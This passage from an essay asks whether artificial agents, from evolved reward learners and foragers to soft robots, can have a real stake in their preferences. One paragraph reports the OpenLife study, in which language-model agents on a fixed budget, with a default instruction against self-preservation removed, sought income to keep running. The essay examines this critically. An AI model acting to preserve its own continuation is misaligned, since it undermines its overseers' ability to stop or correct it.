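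As before, "Yes" means that the preference is derived in that sense. Learning changes some of the entries about origin and revision, but the revision is limited. The hole-seeker's preferences change with its experience, but it can't evaluate whether holes are worth seeking, and as long as it goes straight to the hole, it collects no evidence for anything else. The last column stays the same because the learning rule changes which outcomes an agent pursues, but not what happens to the agent when it fails to get them.

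A designer can lose control over what an agent pursues without the agent gaining anything to care about. For example, a car that learned its preferences by counting what it observed in a city with bad traffic might come to prefer traffic jams. This would be worse for its passengers but not for the car.

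## Preferences shaped by evolution or by what keeps the agent going

Animals get many of their preferences from evolution, and many of these are for conditions they need to stay alive. Some artificial agents likewise inherit goals that helped earlier agents succeed, and others have to keep variables such as energy or temperature within limits. Either feature might give an agent a stake in the outcome, which a learned preference for holes or traffic jams does not.

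### Searching for the best reward function

The best-known simulations of evolved goals use reinforcement learning, so they evolve a reward function. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) separated the reward that guides an agent's learning from the score used to judge its whole life, which they called fitness. Designers often treat the two as one. The researchers tested many reward functions on learning agents and looked for the one that led to the highest fitness.

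In one experiment, an agent looked for worms on a 3 by 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm, at the end of one of the corridors, and the agent could detect it only from the same square. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The reward had two parts:

$$r = \beta_F \times (1 \text{ if the agent has just eaten, otherwise } 0) + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

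where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is therefore a reward for doing something the agent hasn't done lately.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the agent moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best one found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

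The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its learned model predicted food where the agent had eaten before, and the agent got stuck. The best reward function gives 0.94 for an action the agent last took 20 steps ago, over six times as much as for a meal. This kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor.

The other experiment put two boxes in the corners of a larger grid. A closed box always contained food, but the agent had to open it and eat immediately, before the food escaped. Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating and also gave a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 whenever a box was half open. Agents rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box until it closed again, while agents with the best function ran back and forth between the two. In another version, no food was available for the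 first half of the agent's life. The best function there still favoured opening boxes, so the agent had learned to do it by the time food arrived.

The researchers shaped the winning reward functions by defining fitness as eating, though their influence is less obvious than in the food agent's preferences, where a designer set the 2 and the 0 by hand. If they had counted collisions with walls instead, the same search would have produced agents that sought out walls. Eating also doesn't help the agent survive. It lives for 10,000 steps whether it eats 400 worms or none, so reversing its reward function would lower its score without shortening its life.

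### Survival without a score

A researcher can also drop the fitness score and let agents that last longer leave more copies. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, tried this in a virtual Petri dish. A simulated body moves around the dish, and a controller with 20 adjustable numbers helps to steer it. When a controller's internal clock runs out, a mutated copy of one of the controllers still running takes over the body. The clock runs down twenty times more slowly near food, so controllers that keep the body there have more time to leave descendants. The controllers never receive a reward or a reading of the clock.

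Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes and repeated each condition three times. In a version of the dish where controllers needed their local sensors, the share of time spent near food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86%. In an easier version, where a weak built-in signal already guided the body towards the food, the controllers evolved a constant backward push that kept the body just inside the feeding area without using any sensors. In another version, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors halfway through. Controllers that could no longer evolve steered away from the food, while populations that were still evolving recovered.

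Shkolnikov concedes that persistence still acts as a fitness criterion for the population, although no controller receives it as a goal. The designer also decided what makes a controller persist. If the clock ran slowly far from food, the same process would presumably produce controllers that avoided food and lasted just as long. Avoiding food would not harm them, just as reversing the chemotaxis agent's preference does not harm that agent.

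*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes a weaker kind of selection. Its program rejects any offspring that needs more than a set amount of resources to run, but among those that pass, it does not favor the ones that need less, as a score would. The designers still influence the result in other ways. For example, the program brings back older types from an archive when the population becomes too uniform.

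*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) has the simulation closest to natural selection. Up to 450 prey and 50 predators share a square arena. Prey eat food that appears at random, and predators eat prey. Every agent uses energy all the time, and more when it moves. It dies if its energy falls below zero, and it may die earlier depending on its age and energy. An agent with plenty of energy may have a child, which inherits, with small random changes, the four numbers that set its parent's rewards for eating, moving, being close to prey and being close to predators. The child doesn't inherit its parent's behaviour and has to learn from scratch.

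Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for 10.24 million steps, or nearly 500 generations of prey. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for being near predators, which they interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for being near predators and a strong reward for being near other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have made individual fear less necessary.

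Nobody chose these rewards, and an agent whose rewards are badly wrong is unlikely to survive. If someone reversed a prey agent's reward for eating, it would learn to avoid food, then run out of energy and disappear, along with everything it had learned. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection gave real organisms internal drives that rule out dangerous actions before those actions kill them. Fear is a good example, because an animal killed by a predator can't learn from the encounter.

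But evolved rewards don't always benefit the agent that has them. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the predators with fixed pits, and agents lost 10 units of energy each time they hit one. In all five runs where the population survived, agents evolved a positive reward for being close to pits. Food tended to collect there, but many agents also died there. Predators that could catch prey from a wide range of angles tended to evolve a negative reward for eating, although they would starve without prey. The researchers suggest that this stopped the predators from wiping out their food supply. In one run, predators with high rewards for eating died out after the prey population collapsed.

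Selection favours whatever makes a lineage last, even if it harms the individual, as when Millikan's squirrels zigzag on a busy road. Kanagawa and Doya also tuned the rules for birth and death so that both populations would last long enough to evolve. The same experiment would work with active inference agents if they inherited log preferences instead of rewards. Active inference researchers often say that evolution gave animals their preferences, but they seem to have done little to simulate this process.

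### Preferring a state of the body

Another way to link preferences to survival is to define them over readings from inside the agent's body, such as its temperature. Researchers call these readings interoceptive signals.

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, propose that evolution has given animals prior expectations about their bodies, for example that blood sugar will stay near a certain level. A reading that departs from this level produces a prediction error, and the animal acts to remove it. Reflexes can remove some errors, as when an overheated animal sweats, but they can't deal with hunger, because the animal has to find food and its blood sugar may not rise until minutes or hours after it eats.

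Pezzulo and colleagues propose that an animal learns a model linking what it does now to the signals it will later get from its body. If the model predicts that eating a burger will raise its blood glucose, the animal wants the burger because of that expected effect, and can go after it before its blood sugar gets dangerously low.

Researchers have developed the same idea within reinforcement learning. In Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, an agent's "drive" is its distance from an ideal internal state, the set point:

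$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

where $h_i$ is the current value of an internal variable, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and m and n control how steeply drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. For example, take one variable with n = 3 and m = 2, and a meal that raises it by 3 units:

| Distance below the set point | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
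|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27.0 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | −1.8 |

The same meal is worth more to a hungrier agent, and it becomes a punishment when it takes a nearly full agent past its set point. The food agent, by contrast, has a log preference of 2 for food even when it has just eaten. Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive can be read as surprise, −ln p(H), where H is the bodily state. The log preference for a bodily state is then the negative of its drive, so a preference distribution over bodily states can express the same goal.

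They also proved that an agent that gives less weight to later rewards maximises its total weighted reward exactly when it minimises its total distance from the set point, weighted in the same way. If it weighted all rewards equally, they would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a route that took the agent to the edge of starvation would score as well as a direct route to the same end state. Later work such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines this approach with deep learning.

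However, the drive function has no limit beyond which the agent dies. Drive keeps growing as the agent moves away from the set point, so a designer who wants such a limit has to add a separate rule.

### A forager that can die

Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) simulate an active inference agent in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*. The agent comes from the same Cape Town group as Solms's agent. It lives on a 6 by 6 grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. It has three needs (food, water and air) and prefers readings close to full on each. It starts every trial full. Its food and water levels fall by one unit per step, and the trial ends if either reaches zero. A trial lasts up to 60 steps, and each agent runs 100 trials on the same map.

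The agent's readings of its own body are unreliable, and the researchers tested different ways of dividing a fixed amount of precision among them. One agent divided it equally, so that each reading was right 65% of the time. Another raised the accuracy to 90% for whichever need it believed was most urgent, which lowered the others to about 57%. Over 11 maps with 32 runs each, the second agent survived 41.4% of its trials, compared with 19.9% for the first. An agent that favored its least urgent need did worse than both. Even a planner with an exact model of the world survived only about 66% of the time.

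When food or water runs out, the program ends the trial and counts a death. It then starts the next trial with every need full, and the agent keeps what it has learned. An agent that survives 41.4% of its trials dies about 59 times in a run, and one that survives 19.9% dies about 80 times. If someone reversed its preferences, the agent would presumably seek empty readings and die in nearly every trial, but the program would still start each new trial with every need full.

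In this simulation, running out of air doesn't end a trial and only makes water tiles less attractive to the agent. In the follow-up study, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, running out of air is fatal. The agent goes under water to drink and loses air there, which it can recover only on land. The preferences are for food and water tiles instead of bodily readings, and one kind of agent adjusts them to its needs. Its log preference for food is 15 minus its estimated food level, which runs from 0 to 10, and the rule for water is the same. If it estimates its food level at 7 and its water level at 3, its log preferences are 8 for food and 12 for water, which makes water about 55 times as probable as food under its preferences.

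On the 11 original maps, agents with fixed preferences survived for 56% of a 120-step episode on average, and agents that adjusted their preferences survived for 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 72 further maps, adjusting preferences added about 8 percentage points. Many of those maps were very hard. In preliminary runs on 51 of them, the agent with fixed preferences survived only 10 steps (8.3% of the episode), as long as a full supply of food or water lasts.

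The two studies show that a preference and a survival rule are separate parts of the program, and a designer can include either without the other. In the earlier study, the agent has a preference about air, but running out of it isn't fatal, while in the later one running out is fatal, but the agent has no direct preference about air. In animals, natural selection tends to align preferences with survival.

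The rule for adjusting preferences has a flaw that evolution would select against. When the agent believes that its food or water is almost gone, the rule sets the log preference for the other resource, and for empty tiles, to −500. This makes the agent go straight for what it lacks. But if both were almost gone, food, water and empty tiles would all get −500, while poison would keep its usual −4. The agent would then prefer poison to food by 496 nats. This caused no problems in the experiments, because the two emergencies never coincided and the maps contained no poison.

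### Robots that can be damaged

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that are vulnerable to damage, whereas engineers normally try to make robots tough. The robots would be made of soft materials, which can tear or be punctured, with sensors throughout the body to detect its condition. Each robot would have to regulate its own state, and its goals would follow from what it needed to stay intact. Man and Damasio hoped that such machines might eventually have something equivalent to feelings.

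In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven of Google tested part of the idea in software by training a neural network to recognise pictures of digits or clothing. The network's classifications changed how fast its own artificial neurons learned. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the meanings of the categories kept changing. Although the network has no physical body that can be damaged, its classifications affect the system that produces them. In Grimbly's forager, by contrast, a low food level has no effect on the agent's ability to think before the program counts it as dead.

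Other recent systems have real running costs. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) left six language-model agents running on the internet for about twelve weeks. These agents do not use active inference and have no preference distribution. Each model call uses part of a fixed monthly budget, and running out counts as death. The researchers also removed some of the software's default instructions, including one that discouraged self-preservation. The agents looked for ways to earn money, and although several channels blocked them, the project received some outside income.

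Masumori and colleagues argue that the budget gives the agents a norm, because it lets them succeed or fail at continuing to exist. The costs are real, since somebody has to pay for the computing. But the researchers wrote the rule that an empty budget means death, and they stepped in to help. Early on, the system woke one agent every five minutes, which used up most of its daily budget until the researchers lengthened the interval. The agents also keep their memories and descriptions of themselves in files, so someone could presumably refill the budget and restart a "dead" agent. When an agent writes about wanting to continue, it may be repeating what people have written about survival.

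### Purposes beyond staying alive

Even a real need to survive would explain only some of what people do. Bruineberg makes this objection in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’* to accounts on which all action serves to keep bodily variables within limits. Such accounts can explain why somebody avoids a scalding shower, but not why a philosopher finishes a sentence one way rather than another or skips dinner to finish a paper. Shaking an outstretched hand usually makes no difference to a person's survival, though refusing could be an insult or a political statement.

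Bruineberg thinks that these purposes come from social practices. A footballer learns through training to see a gap between two defenders as something to run into, and this has little to do with food or body temperature. He adds that active inference agents need expectations about a better world than the one they are in, and that people get these from parents and teachers. Learning how things usually go isn't enough. The food agent learned in this way, and it lost its preference for food after a month without any.

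The objection is convincing against the claim that survival explains every purpose. Once the needs of Grimbly's forager are met, for example, it has nothing left to do except keep them met and gather information. But the objection doesn't rule out the weaker claim that nothing can matter to an agent unless it first has something to lose.

Some enactivists have looked for norms that go beyond bodily survival but still come from the agent. Kiverstein and colleagues explain that machines that produce and maintain their own bodies have proved difficult to build, and that Di Paolo proposed that an agent could instead have patterns of behaviour that maintain themselves. In an earlier simulation, he evolved robots that moved towards light and kept the activity of their artificial neurons within a certain range. When he swapped their left and right sensors, they moved away from the light at first,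 but their neural activity left its range, which triggered changes in the connections between neurons. Some eventually learned to approach the light again.

In 2014, Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran built a simulated robot whose controller records how it moved in each situation. Repeating a pattern of movement strengthens it, and the pattern fades if the robot stops using it. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that self-sustaining habits like these could be a basis for an agent's values and goals, much as self-production is for an organism.

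Reversing a habit shows the weakness of this idea. Suppose the robot usually circles a lamp to the left, and someone pushes it to the right until it circles that way by itself. The new habit replaces the old one and sustains itself equally well. A habit can also harm whoever has it, as smoking does. So a habit having something to lose doesn't mean the robot does. Kiverstein and colleagues could reply that an agent's identity consists partly of many habits that support one another. Losing one would make little difference, but losing most of them might end the agent even if its body still worked.

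### Does a simulated death count as a stake?

The agents differ in what reversing their preferences would cost them:

| Agent | Effect of reversing its preferences | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Worm-eater with an evolved reward | It eats fewer worms | Nothing, since its life has a fixed length |
| Prey with evolved rewards | It avoids food and runs out of energy | Its place in the simulation and everything it has learned |
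| Forager with three needs | It lets its food and water run down | The rest of a 60-step trial |
| Language model agent with a budget | It spends its money sooner | Its activity, until someone pays again |
| Soft robot | It exposes itself to damage | Parts of its body, until someone repairs them |
| Robot with habits | It develops different habits | The old habits |

These losses can still count when a designer chose to make them happen, though critics may disagree. A bacterium made in a laboratory gets its needs from its makers and still starves without food, and a robot's motors stop when its battery is flat, whatever anyone intended.

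A deeper problem with simulated needs is that the program's calculations would be the same if the needs were called something else. If the forager's food, water and air were renamed ink, paper and toner, the program would describe a printer that fails when any of its supplies runs out. Hardly anyone would say that paper matters to this program. Functionalists have to treat the two versions alike because their organisation is the same, so they must accept either that paper does matter to it or that neither version is organised richly enough for anything to matter. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that the rule about dying wasn't enough to give the forager a stake.

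A real battery avoids the problem about names, but a robot with a flat battery normally waits until someone charges it. A designer could add a penalty by making the robot erase its memory whenever the battery runs out. This would be a loss to the robot only if its memory already mattered to it, so the penalty alone would not make an indifferent robot care.

Enactivists have a way out of this circle. Bogotá's *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* applies their account of value to a bacterium swimming towards glucose. On this view, the processes that move the bacterium towards food are the same ones that break down without it. A robot's battery powers its motors and its computer, but the motors and the computer don't make or repair each other.

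Being easy to restart after its battery runs flat doesn't on its own show that a robot has nothing at stake. Some bacteria form spores that stay inactive for years and then start growing again, and few enactivists would conclude that these bacteria have nothing at stake. A stronger argument is that the robot has no part in making itself.

Man and Damasio's soft robot would come closer to having a stake than the simulated agents. Nobody could delete a tear in its skin by changing a line of code, and a badly torn robot might be unable to do anything about the damage. On the enactive view, it would still fall short if people made and replaced its skin. A robot that repaired its own skin with material it had to find would meet more of the enactivists' conditions. If someone reversed its preference for that material, it would gradually lose the body it needed to search for anything.
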